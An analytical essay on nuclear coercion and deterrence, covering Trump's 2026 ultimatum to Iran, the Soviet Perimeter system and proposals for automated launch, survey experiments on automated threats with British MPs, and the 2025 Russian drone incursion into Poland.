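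That morning Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" and that he didn't want this to happen, "but it probably will", according to NPR's *Trump warns 'a whole civilization will die tonight'* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that destroying infrastructure without distinguishing civilian from military targets would be a war crime.

Iran was defiant in public. Its army dismissed Trump's "arrogant rhetoric", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Trump warns 'whole civilization will die' in Iran if ultimatum expires* (2026). The government threatened to retaliate against America's Gulf allies, whose desert cities depend on power and desalinated water. *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'*, by Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues (2026), reports that officials urged young people to form human chains around power plants. Meanwhile, air strikes hit two bridges and a train station.

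Less than two hours before the deadline, Trump called off the larger attack, on condition that Iran accept a two-week ceasefire and reopen the strait. Fortune's *Trump agrees 2 week ceasefire* (2026) reports that he also called a ten-point Iranian peace plan workable. The ceasefire began the next day.

This is the best evidence for Trump's approach. Iran had just rejected a Pakistani draft for a 45-day truce, then agreed to stop fighting within hours of an extreme threat. But the threat wasn't the only pressure on Iran, which had endured more than five weeks of bombing. Pakistan was also mediating, and Trump accepted Iran's own plan as a basis for talks. He had reason to stop too, because the closure had caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The ultimatum was also quite predictable in form. It named the targets, the condition and the hour of the deadline, so Iran had to guess only whether Trump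 meant it.

The settlement didn't last. Talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. By June Trump was threatening a "harsh attack". *Trump’s renewed threats against Iran reek of desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, called the country unmoved by "manufactured deadlines". A state broadcaster would probably say so however worried its government was, but fighting resumed on 8 July despite a further agreement. The crisis over the strait was still going on in early December.

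Assurance was a serious difficulty throughout, because Iranian leaders could reasonably doubt that negotiating would keep them safe. In June 2025 Israel had attacked Iran two days before a scheduled round of American-Iranian nuclear talks, and American bombers had joined the attack nine days later. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) describes repeated claims of impending peace followed by more military action, and suggests that Trump may be feigning irrationality. Either way, the broken promises give a target much the same reason to doubt that making a concession will bring peace.

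### Have conditions changed since Nixon?

Seitz and Talmadge identify two other problems besides assurance. Leaders struggle to convince anyone that they are truly mad, and erratic behaviour makes it hard to tell what they want. They think Trump has earned a reputation as reckless but still sensitive to consequences, partly because he retreated on tariffs when markets fell in April 2025. Some people on Wall Street used the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out", to describe such retreats.

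They were writing mainly about trade, four months before the Iran war. Since then it has been much harder to say that Trump always backs down, which has probably eased the credibility problem and made the assurance problem worse. A leader who sometimes attacks and sometimes relents, with no obvious connection to what the target does, is close to the kind of madman McManus expects to do badly.

Andrew Latham, a political scientist at Macalester College, argues in Asia Times that unpredictability suited Nixon's time better than it suits Trump's. Information travelled slowly through diplomats and intelligence officers, so a leader could stay ambiguous for longer. Soviet leaders were cautious and feared miscalculation. Nixon's outbursts stood out because the American government normally looked orderly. Now people scrutinise threats online within minutes, rivals such as Iran and Russia expect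 volatility, and Trump reverses himself so often that his reversals have become predictable.

The last of these points is the strongest, and it fits McManus's distinction between a leader who has snapped over one issue and one who always behaves that way. The point about slow information is less convincing. Scarce information made Nixon's temper harder to examine closely, but in 1969 it also hid much of the signal. Latham says the 1969 alert seems to have reinforced Soviet caution, while Seitz and Talmadge say Moscow eventually detected it. Both claims go further than the known Soviet evidence.

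Some commentators give Trump more credit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Politics of Uncertainty* (2026) argues that raising the threat and then stepping back has often won him an advantage in negotiations, but adds that allies can no longer predict him either. In a crisis, allies who don't know what Washington will do may take their own precautions, which a rival would also have to interpret.

Latham accepts that limited uncertainty can deter. The United States doesn't say whether it would fight if China attacked Taiwan, and he thinks this keeps Beijing cautious without committing anyone to automatic escalation. The policy doesn't require an American president to seem mad, and China can avoid the risk of an American military response by not attacking.

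## Threatening to let a machine decide: Perimeter and an experiment on British MPs

A computer that controls nuclear weapons launches them when the conditions in its program are met, and doesn't assess whether retaliation makes sense unless someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a leader who switches on an automatic launch system can therefore commit himself more firmly to retaliation than he could with an ordinary threat.

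They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to, but this works only if the other driver sees him do it.

Most other ways of making a nuclear threat believable, such as alerts, public promises and letting junior officers launch, leave the final decision to a person, so the rival can still hope that nobody will start a nuclear war. An automated threat removes that hope without raising doubts about the leader's sanity. In one respect it is the opposite of the madman strategy, because the leader announces exactly what will trigger the machine. The rival must still wonder whether the machine exists and whether it will malfunction.

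### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system and first tested it in 1984, but not in order to make threats. Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, gave them another way to get the order out. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the main stages, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a book on Russia's nuclear forces, adds technical detail:

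1. The supreme commander authorises this kind of retaliation in advance, probably early in a conflict.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.
3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it can't, authority to launch passes to officers in a protected bunker.
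5. If the officers give the order, command rockets take off and broadcast launch codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch even if their crews do nothing.

Perimeter is only semi-automatic because the officers in the bunker can refuse to launch. They receive launch authority only after bombs have exploded on Soviet soil and nobody in Moscow is answering.

The designers originally planned an automatic version. The supreme commander could have started the system at the first warning of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless he sent an order to stop within a set time. This would have let a leader with a doubtful warning and only minutes to decide start the countdown instead of ordering a launch, then cancel it if the warning proved false. But the order to stop might not have got through. According to the chapter, the planners rejected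 the automatic version, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it.

Former Soviet officials disagree about this. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with them as the Soviet Union was collapsing. General Danilevich recalled that the military had explored automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military had deployed an automatic trigger, to be switched on only in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) calls Perimeter a "killer nuclear robot" and doesn't mention officers. The version with officers seems more likely, since the chapter and Danilevich both support it. However, the chapter relies on a handful of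 published reports and concedes that there is almost no public information about the Russian command system.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not use the system to frighten anyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American bomber sets off a Soviet doomsday machine before the Soviet Union has announced it, and the title character points out that a secret machine deters nobody. Perimeter could still be useful if only the Soviet leader and his commanders knew about it, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate after his death would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. There is no evidence that it ever influenced a leader in this way.

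Ford believes that Russia still has Perimeter in service. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a Russian news agency report that the system has been upgraded. It is no longer secret, and Medvedev alluded to it during his exchange with Trump in 2025. But a system set off by nuclear explosions on Russian soil is of little use for coercion, because other countries can avoid triggering it by not attacking Russia with nuclear weapons. To coerce a rival, Russia would need a machine that responded to something the rival wanted to do.

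### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States build a system of its own, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, were cutting the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. An enemy might then hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could retaliate.

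*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed this up as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O’Brien, 2019) replied that the idea should stay "a dead issue". False alarms are the most obvious objection, and an article in War on the Rocks warns that automated systems often lack the kind of context Petrov used in 1983.

Hacking is another danger. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of their paper, cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could break into their opponent's nuclear command network did so. An intruder might block or fake an order in a network that only carries messages, but in an automatic launch system they might start a war or disable the retaliation meant to deter one.

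The United States also may not need such a system. Ford notes that neither Russia nor China has found a way to track American missile submarines in the deep ocean, so these should survive a surprise attack. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the submarines still need someone to give the order to fire. That is a real weakness, but tougher communications and clear rules of succession would reduce it without letting a computer start a nuclear war.

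### The Estonia experiments

No state is known to have used an automatic launch system to coerce a rival, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. They asked people to imagine that it is 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty commitment to defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. The researchers wrote three versions of his threat:

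| Kind of threat | What happens if NATO crosses the line | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Russia's radar and satellites could detect it, and Putin doesn't mention nuclear weapons | Left open |
| Explicit, under human control | Russia launches at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries | Putin |
| Explicit, automated | The same, as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft | A computer |

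In September 2023 the researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public. Everyone read the ambiguous threat first, then one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random.

They repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. This time they left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might let a person override it. In October 2024 they gave the revised wording to 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, they showed each one all three threats, with the two explicit threats in random order.

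The ambiguous threat was the least effective. In the 2023 study, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after an ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line was 54% after the ambiguous threat and 45% after the explicit one. The type of threat made less difference to MPs, who on average put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat and 38.5% after the explicit threat under human control.

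These results count against keeping a rival guessing about whether nuclear weapons are involved at all. The order of the questions may have exaggerated the difference, since respondents might have assumed that the second, harsher threat called for a stronger reaction than the first. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little evidence of this kind of problem.

But clear threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. Automating the threat didn't measurably add to these effects.

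The next table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control:

| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear use if NATO crosses the line? | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No measurable difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Should Britain help cross the line? | Less support | No measurable difference | Support about 9 points lower |
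| How likely is accidental nuclear use if NATO does not cross it? | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No measurable difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the 2023 study, automation raised the share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%. But 42% to 47% still supported crossing it after an explicit threat of either kind. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects of automation "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

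### Why MPs backed away from a threat they found no more believable

The wording doesn't explain why MPs found the automated threat no more believable than Putin's own, because the public read the same wording in February 2024 and did find the automated threat more believable. The small number of MPs is not a good explanation either. The survey of MPs detected a difference of about 4 points between the ambiguous threat and the explicit one under human control, so it would probably have detected a 12-point effect of automation.

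Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, but add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. It is harder to explain why support for crossing the line still fell by 9 points, or about ten of the 117 MPs.

MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. People often dislike unknown odds, and an MP might prefer a limited loss in Estonia to a nuclear risk that nobody can estimate. This uncertainty shouldn't affect a simple calculation of expected loss, because a risk that is equally likely to be 20% or 58% averages 39% and gives the same expected loss as a known risk of 39%.

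Automation may also give politicians an excuse to back down. It may be easier to tell voters that Britain backed down because of an unprecedented machine than because Putin had made another threat. Automation would then work by making it less embarrassing to give in, even if MPs found the threat no more believable.

The survey didn't test either explanation. MPs also saw the two explicit threats one after the other, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. The result is a reason to take automated threats seriously, but it is fairly weak evidence of how a British cabinet would respond to a real missile threat.

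### Why expecting accidents may not help the threat

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. But they asked about accidents that would happen even if NATO respected Putin's line. A machine that might fire by mistake whatever NATO does creates the same assurance problem as an erratic leader.

In the 2023 study, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by about 12 points and of respecting it by about 13. The perceived additional risk from crossing therefore hardly changed, yet people became more opposed to crossing. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO backed down, or they may have wanted less to do with a frightening situation.

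The MPs' answers show a similar pattern. With Putin in control, they saw a 38.5% chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line and a 26.3% chance of accidental use if it didn't, a difference of about 12 points. With a computer in control, the difference was about 11 points. The comparison is rough because MPs may have had different time periods in mind for the two questions. Still, they seem to have thought that most of the danger would exist whatever NATO did.

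The accident risk would probably be greater than Perimeter's, because a machine built for coercion has to react earlier. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The machine in the experiment launches when early-warning systems detect a missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Soviet satellites reported missiles that did not exist in 1983, and NATO might send up aircraft for a patrol or an exercise. If the Russian machine misread either, no one could step in to call it a false alarm, as Petrov did.

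### Proving that the machine is switched on

In the experiments' scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had switched the system on. This let the researchers test a strong version of the threat, but a government in a real crisis would rarely be so sure. In *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, Horowitz pointed out that a state can hardly prove to a rival how it has set its software.

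The driver in the game of chicken has an easier task, since anyone can see a steering wheel lying in the road. A government could show its rival the source code, but Schwartz and Horowitz think this very unlikely, because the rival might find a weakness in it. Even after seeing the code, the rival couldn't be sure that the real system was running it, or that nobody would change it later.

The rival would also have good reasons to doubt that the threat was really automated. Leaders dislike giving up control over decisions this important. A leader who bluffed successfully would get the benefits of an automated threat without the risk of an accident, so an announcement alone proves little. In 1959, 25 years before the first test of Perimeter, Khrushchev said that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically".

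Doubt could make an already modest effect very small. Suppose automation adds 12 percentage points to the perceived chance of nuclear use when the target is certain the machine is on, and nothing when it is certain the machine is off. A target that thinks there is a one-in-four chance the machine is on would then raise its estimate by only 3 points. Doubt might reduce the effect by less than this, because some people in the survey may have doubted the intelligence reports, in which case the 12 points already reflect some disbelief.

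Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target doesn't have to be certain, because even a reasonable chance that the machine is on might worry it enough to consider backing down. They suggest several things that could make the claim more believable:

- **A desperate situation.** A leader who is losing a war may be willing to take a risk that he would normally refuse. This seems plausible, but it would make bluffing more tempting too.
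- **Distrust of the army.** An autocrat who doubts that his officers would obey a launch order has a reason to prefer a computer.
- **A public demonstration.** A test could show that the machine is able to launch a missile. It wouldn't show that the machine was switched on during a later crisis.
- **A public announcement.** A leader who lies about the machine damages his reputation if someone exposes him. But a bluff is hard to expose for the same reason that a true claim is hard to prove.
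- **Intelligence.** Spies or intercepted messages would probably be the best evidence. The threatening state would have to hope that its rival's spies succeeded, and the rival would have to ask whether someone had planted what they found.

The leader also has to decide whether anyone can override the machine. If he secretly keeps an override, he can stop a mistaken launch, but he still controls the decision, and a rival who suspects this will expect him to use the override. Without one, the threat is stronger, but he can't correct a false alarm. To solve the assurance problem, he needs some way to turn the machine off after a settlement.

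The most dangerous case is a real machine that the rival thinks is a bluff. NATO might send aircraft to Estonia because it expected Putin to back down, and the computer would launch anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, so NATO couldn't easily rule out a Russian claim to have such a machine. Ford thinks national leaders would be very reluctant to hand this decision to a computer. He is probably right about most of them, but a government that relied on that judgement might dismiss a true warning.

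## Message or malfunction: the Russian drones over Poland in 2025

More than 30 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, while Russia was attacking neighbouring Ukraine. NATO aircraft shot down at least three of them. Polish leaders accused Russia of sending the drones deliberately, Belarus blamed electronic jamming, and Russia denied having targeted Poland. Polish prosecutors closed their investigation a year later without publishing a conclusion about the motive.

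The incident did not lead to fighting between Russia and NATO. The drones had no pilots who could reveal what they were for. Writers on autonomous weapons have mostly studied this problem through invented crises, and the Polish case is a rough check on their predictions.

### The night of 9–10 September

The first drone crossed the border at about 11:30 p.m., and more followed until about 6:30 the next morning. Poland closed several airports, including Warsaw's. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Polish airspace had been violated 19 times and that the military had confirmed shooting down three drones, the last at 6:45 a.m. (Polish government, *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation*, 2025). These were the first shots NATO was known to have fired since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (The Moscow Times, *Poland Says Its Fighter Jets Shot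 Down Russian Drones*, 2025).

The aircraft that fired on the drones were Polish and Dutch. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the Dutch defence ministry later confirmed that its pilots had taken part and released a picture of an F-35 fighter with a drone painted under the canopy.

Nobody died, but an American-made Sidewinder missile from an F-35 tore open a house in the village of Wyryki, as Hromadske reported in *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Press captions wrongly blamed debris from a Russian drone. Prosecutors found that the pilot had acted lawfully, but the public will not learn whether the pilot or the equipment was at fault. Poland has therefore left open the same kind of doubt about its ally's missile as there is about Russia's drones.

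Tusk asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened. He did not invoke Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and he told parliament that Poland was not at war. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defence along its eastern border.

### How the drones flew

Many of the drones were Gerberas, a cheap Russian model based on the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Gerberas can carry explosives, but Russia usually uses them to distract air defences from more dangerous weapons. By the day after the incursion, prosecutors had found no explosives in the drones they had recovered, some of which were made of polystyrene, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025).

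The drones were almost certainly not autonomous weapon systems. No public evidence suggests that they selected targets, and most carried no warhead. Gerberas normally use satellite navigation to follow a route that someone enters before launch. Some also carry a modem that lets an operator track or redirect them.

Polish officials have not published how these drones navigated. Some contained Polish SIM cards, according to *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The cards could have connected the drones to Polish mobile networks, but they are only weak evidence of a plan to reach Poland. Drones attacking western Ukraine could also use Polish networks near the border, and a Ukrainian website had already reported that Polish and Lithuanian cards had been found in Russian equipment two months earlier.

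A pilot who strays across a border can answer a radio call, follow an intercepting aircraft or explain himself after landing. When three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew through Estonian airspace for 12 minutes later that September, Estonia could at least assume that trained crews were at the controls. The drones over Poland had no pilots aboard, so Poland had to judge whether the incursion was deliberate from the drones' routes, their contents and the statements of governments it did not trust.

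### What the governments said

Tusk argued that the drones' direction showed intent. Earlier stray drones had come from Ukraine, and he was willing to attribute those to errors, disorientation or minor provocations. This time, he said, a significant number had flown in directly from Belarus, Russia's ally. Russia and Belarus were also due to begin Zapad, a large military exercise, on 12 September. Tusk linked the drones to this exercise, which he believed rehearsed an attack on the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland to Lithuania. As in October 1969, the timing of an exercise made ambiguous moves look more threatening.

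Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, thought Moscow "wanted to test the readiness of NATO allies", as Liang (2025) reported in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. Russian officials denied targeting Polish territory and implied that their drones could not fly that far, but the wreckage showed that they could. If Gerbera drones could not normally reach central Poland, someone must have modified these, which would make an accident less likely.

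Russia also said that it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, according to DW, a German broadcaster. This statement fits every explanation, because a drone that strayed would not have been part of a plan, and sending unarmed decoys to watch NATO's reaction would arguably not be an attack.

Belarus gave the most detailed explanation of the incursion as an accident. General Pavel Muraveiko, the chief of its general staff, said that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had sent the drones off course. He said that Belarusian forces had shot some down and had exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania.

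Jamming is more plausible than a series of separate faults. If 300 drones each independently had a 1% chance of going astray, about three would stray on an average night, and 30 would be almost impossible. Jamming can push many off course together because they all depend on the same satellite signals. In May 2026, three Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia ended up in Latvia, reportedly because of jamming. Ukraine had no obvious reason to test NATO, so that incident suggests that drones can cross an alliance border by accident, although it involved far fewer drones than the one in Poland.

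Three days after the incursion, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would take a few days to establish whether Russia had meant the drones to enter Poland (Martewicz, 2025, *Poland scrambles jets, shuts key airport amid drone threat*). If it had, he said, that would be "a highly escalatory move". NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless and unacceptable whatever Russia had intended. Rutte's position was more useful to NATO because the alliance could strengthen its defences without first proving a motive.

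### What the investigation found

Military prosecutors in Lublin closed the main case in October 2026 because they could not identify who had personally ordered and directed the incursion. They did not doubt that the drones were Russian. Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators found the remains of more than 30 drones in 27 places. They traced the flights to mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in Russian-occupied territory.

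The drones flew far into Poland before running out of fuel. One came down near Mniszków, 300 kilometres from Belarus, and another in the north, about 80 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. According to the newspaper, only a few flew over Belarus on the way. This weakens Tusk's argument about the drones' direction, which depended on a significant number having taken that route.

The prosecutors' assessment of the motive is secret. The newspaper's unnamed sources say investigators lean towards the view that the incursion was deliberate, meant to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. The investigators' view deserves some weight because they examined the wreckage and flight paths, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

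The lack of warheads may be better public evidence of intent. If jamming had diverted a random part of the attack on Ukraine, some of the drones that entered Poland should have been attack drones carrying explosives. A group made up mostly of decoys looks more like a deliberate choice. But decoys may have cheaper navigation equipment and be easier to jam, and the authorities have not disclosed whether the drones NATO shot down were armed.

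If Sikorski is right, the incursion was meant at least partly to find out what a rival would do, not only to send a signal. A government preparing an attack would want to know that too, so Poland could be sure the incursion was deliberate and still not know how worried to be.

### Weighing three explanations

An invented example shows how an officer might weigh the evidence. Suppose she hears only that something Russian has crossed the border. She puts the chance that it is a signal, which includes a test of NATO's reaction, at 50%, the chance that it malfunctioned or was jammed at 45%, and the chance that it is preparation for an attack at 5%.

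She then learns that dozens of drones have come in over several hours. She estimates how likely such an incursion would be under each explanation and multiplies that by her original figure for that explanation. To turn the products back into percentages, she divides each by their total, 0.385.

| Explanation | Chance before | Likelihood of such an incursion | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
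| Signal | 50% | 0.6 | 0.300 | 78% |
| Preparation for attack | 5% | 0.8 | 0.040 | 10% |
| Malfunction | 45% | 0.1 | 0.045 | 12% |

The owner of the drones now denies sending them on purpose. If it would deny this in all three cases, the officer learns nothing from the denial, because she multiplies every product by the same number, which leaves their proportions unchanged. Even if a guilty government would deny it 95% of the time and an innocent one always would, the chance of malfunction rises only from 11.7% to 12.2%.

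She would learn more from an offer that a guilty government would be reluctant to make, such as letting foreign inspectors read the drones' navigation records. If an innocent government would make this offer half the time and a guilty one 5% of the time, the offer raises the chance of malfunction to 57%.

Her result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1, which reflects her assumption that faults rarely send dozens of drones across a border together. If heavy jamming made this three times as likely, the probability of a malfunction would rise to 28% and that of a signal would fall to 63%. Two competent officers could disagree about the 0.1 figure, especially if one knew more about the jamming that night.

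Although a signal is the most likely explanation, the chance of an attack has doubled to 10%. That might justify moving troops or aircraft as a precaution. The other side would then have to interpret those movements, and if its drones had strayed, it would not know it had done anything to provoke a response.

### A claim of malfunction as a way out

A denial that proves nothing may still be useful if both sides want to avoid a fight. Leys argues this using his hypothetical case of the Turkish jet, which a Russian air-defence battery shoots down after an alleged software fault. Turkey demands American military action, but Washington wants neither to strike Russian forces in Syria nor to refuse to help an ally.

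The possibility of an accident also lets Washington argue that NATO is not obliged to respond with force. It can call for international inspections or for Russia to pull its batteries back. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," and thinks it may not matter whether the fault was real.

The Polish incident offers only partial support. Russia never clearly claimed a malfunction, and Poland rejected Belarus's claim of one, yet Poland did not retaliate. It had other reasons for restraint, since nobody had died, most of the drones were unarmed and a war with Russia would have been disastrous. Doubt about whether the drones had malfunctioned may have mattered more in Washington, where it allowed Rubio to postpone a judgement about escalation.

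An incident in November 2022 fits Leys's argument better. During a Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish and NATO leaders treated the deaths as an accident after concluding that the missile was probably a stray from Ukrainian air defences. But Ukraine was a friend, and nobody suspected it of wanting to attack Poland. Leys recognises that a rival's claim of malfunction is harder to accept, and says that leaders might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility.

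### When doubt makes a crisis worse

Leys's South China Sea case begins with a similar doubt and ends in war. During a period of tension, an autonomous American aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. Both machines are destroyed, along with the records that might have explained what each did. Washington and Beijing accuse each other of starting the fight.

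Leys does not say exactly when doubt calms a crisis and when it makes it worse, but his cases suggest an answer. In the Turkish case, the United States has lost nothing itself and is looking for a reason not to fight. In the South China Sea case, each government has just lost a weapon and may expect another attack within minutes, so waiting to find out what happened is dangerous, especially if the side that fires next gains an advantage.

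In Leys's scenario, American submersibles sink a Chinese cruiser after the two sides agree to a ceasefire. The American government sincerely wants to stop, but it cannot keep its promise because it has lost the satellites it would need to call the submersibles off. This version of the assurance problem has nothing to do with the leader's character.

Leys compares the submersibles to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting on remote islands after the Second World War. Japan could still make a believable peace, because a few stragglers with rifles could do little harm. A machine that can sink a warship is a much greater threat to a settlement. Some writers have proposed deterring enemies with weapons that nobody can recall.

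The drones over Poland did not create this difficulty, since they ran out of fuel within hours. If Moscow had promised to send no more, Poland could have seen the next night whether it was keeping its word. By contrast, a mine with almost no software can stay active after a ceasefire. The danger Leys describes therefore depends on how long a weapon can operate without contact, as well as on whether it chooses its own targets.

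### Lost machines and riskier patrols

Machines also change how much anger an incident causes. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Chinese drone harasses an American fighter on patrol over disputed islands. One of the fighter's autonomous escorts calculates that the fighter is in danger. The escort is too close to shoot, so it rams the drone. Both governments complain and send more unmanned patrols, but neither has a pilot's death to avenge.

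Two real incidents from 2016 suggest that people do react differently when a drone is involved instead of a crew. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January caused an outcry in the United States, but China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December drew much less public attention. The comparison is loose, because detaining sailors differs from taking equipment in other ways too, but the difference in reaction is unsurprising.

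The drawback is that leaders may order patrols they would have thought too dangerous for a crew. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous". Overall, fighting could become more or less common. If each encounter became half as likely to lead to fighting but there were three times as many encounters, fighting would break out 50% more often.

Russia's behaviour in 2025 is consistent with both parts of this argument. It did not retaliate when NATO shot down its drones, whereas it imposed economic sanctions on Turkey in 2015 after Turkey shot down a Russian bomber and one of the crew died. If the Polish operation was deliberate, Russia could test NATO's air defences while losing only plywood and polystyrene drones, and it might not have sent 30 pilots to do the same.

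NATO was also readier to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. It fired at the drones over Poland but not at the MiG-31s over Estonia. Poland benefited from being able to shoot without killing anyone, but the shooting also put more missiles in the air over its own villages. Besides the missile that hit the house, others missed their targets and landed in a field and a forest, Rzeczpospolita reports.

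Replacing soldiers with machines can also weaken a promise to an ally. American troops in South Korea help deter an invasion partly because a president could hardly ignore their deaths. Losing robots would not create the same pressure to respond, so Leys thinks replacing the troops with them could make South Koreans doubt American protection. The United States could program the robots to strike automatically if North Korean forces crossed the border, but then a software fault or a large exercise might start a war.

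### Predictable weapons and clear warnings

Steven Sacks, a security adviser and captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, argues that autonomous weapons deter best when a rival knows exactly what they will do. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023), he imagines a naval blockade by armed machines that their owner has set to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a certain distance. A rival's crewed ships are approaching.

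The outcome depends on whether the machines behave predictably and whether the rival has received a convincing warning:

| | Convincing warning | No convincing warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable machines** | Tripwire: both sides know what crossing the line will bring | One-sided uncertainty: the rival may cross because it doubts a real threat |
| **Unpredictable machines** | Bluff: the rival stays back until it discovers the weakness | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what will happen |

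Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable arrangement. He accepts that a rival may hesitate to attack a weapon it can't predict, but recommends testing autonomous weapons where the rival can watch. A demonstration might make the rival suspect that the weapon's owner has better ones in reserve. But the owner would have to give up some secrecy, and the rival might learn how to defeat the weapon.

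This would help with the kind of uncertainty that Sacks thinks is new. In Schelling's time, strategists worried about what a frightened officer or a third country might do. With autonomous weapons, they also have to worry about software operating in conditions its designers never tested, or software that an enemy has hacked. Sacks cites an early example of unpredictable software from 2017, when Chinese chatbots meant to promote the Communist Party began calling it corrupt and officials took them offline.

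Open testing cannot remove all of this uncertainty. Sacks himself notes that combat often differs from test conditions. He also expects rivals to feed each other misleading data so that the other side's machines learn the wrong lessons.

In the Polish incident, everyone understood what a Gerbera could do. Poland wanted to know whether someone in Russia had chosen to send the drones there, and public tests could not have shown that. A rival needs to understand both how a weapon behaves and what its owner intends, and Sacks's proposal mainly helps with the first.

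Proven reliability could also remove the way out that Leys describes. If public tests persuaded the officer that the owner's drones almost never stray in large numbers, she might lower her estimate of the likelihood that a malfunction would produce such an incursion from 0.1 to 0.01. The probability that the incursion was a malfunction would then fall from 12% to just over 1%. If the drones really had strayed, their owner would find it harder to convince her because it had shown how reliable they were.

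Sacks's advice about clear lines applies more easily to NATO's side of the incident, even though people, not machines, were defending Poland. Individual Russian drones had entered Polish airspace earlier in the war, and NATO had not fired at them. Moscow therefore had reason to wonder what NATO would tolerate, which would have made a test more worthwhile. After September, it knew that NATO would shoot at least some of the time.

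### Machines that send and read signals

The political scientist James Johnson is more pessimistic than Sacks. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), he argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply once machines take part in decisions. Those theories assume that opponents are rational, recognise each other's ability and will to act, and understand both the threat and the promise not to carry it out if they comply.

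In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson argues that a system designed to seize tactical advantages could mistake a show of resolve, or an attempt to calm things down, for the start of an attack. Each side's machines might also send signals their commanders never intended. Johnson cites an early war game in support, but acknowledges that the argument is largely speculative because nobody has seen such systems in a real crisis.

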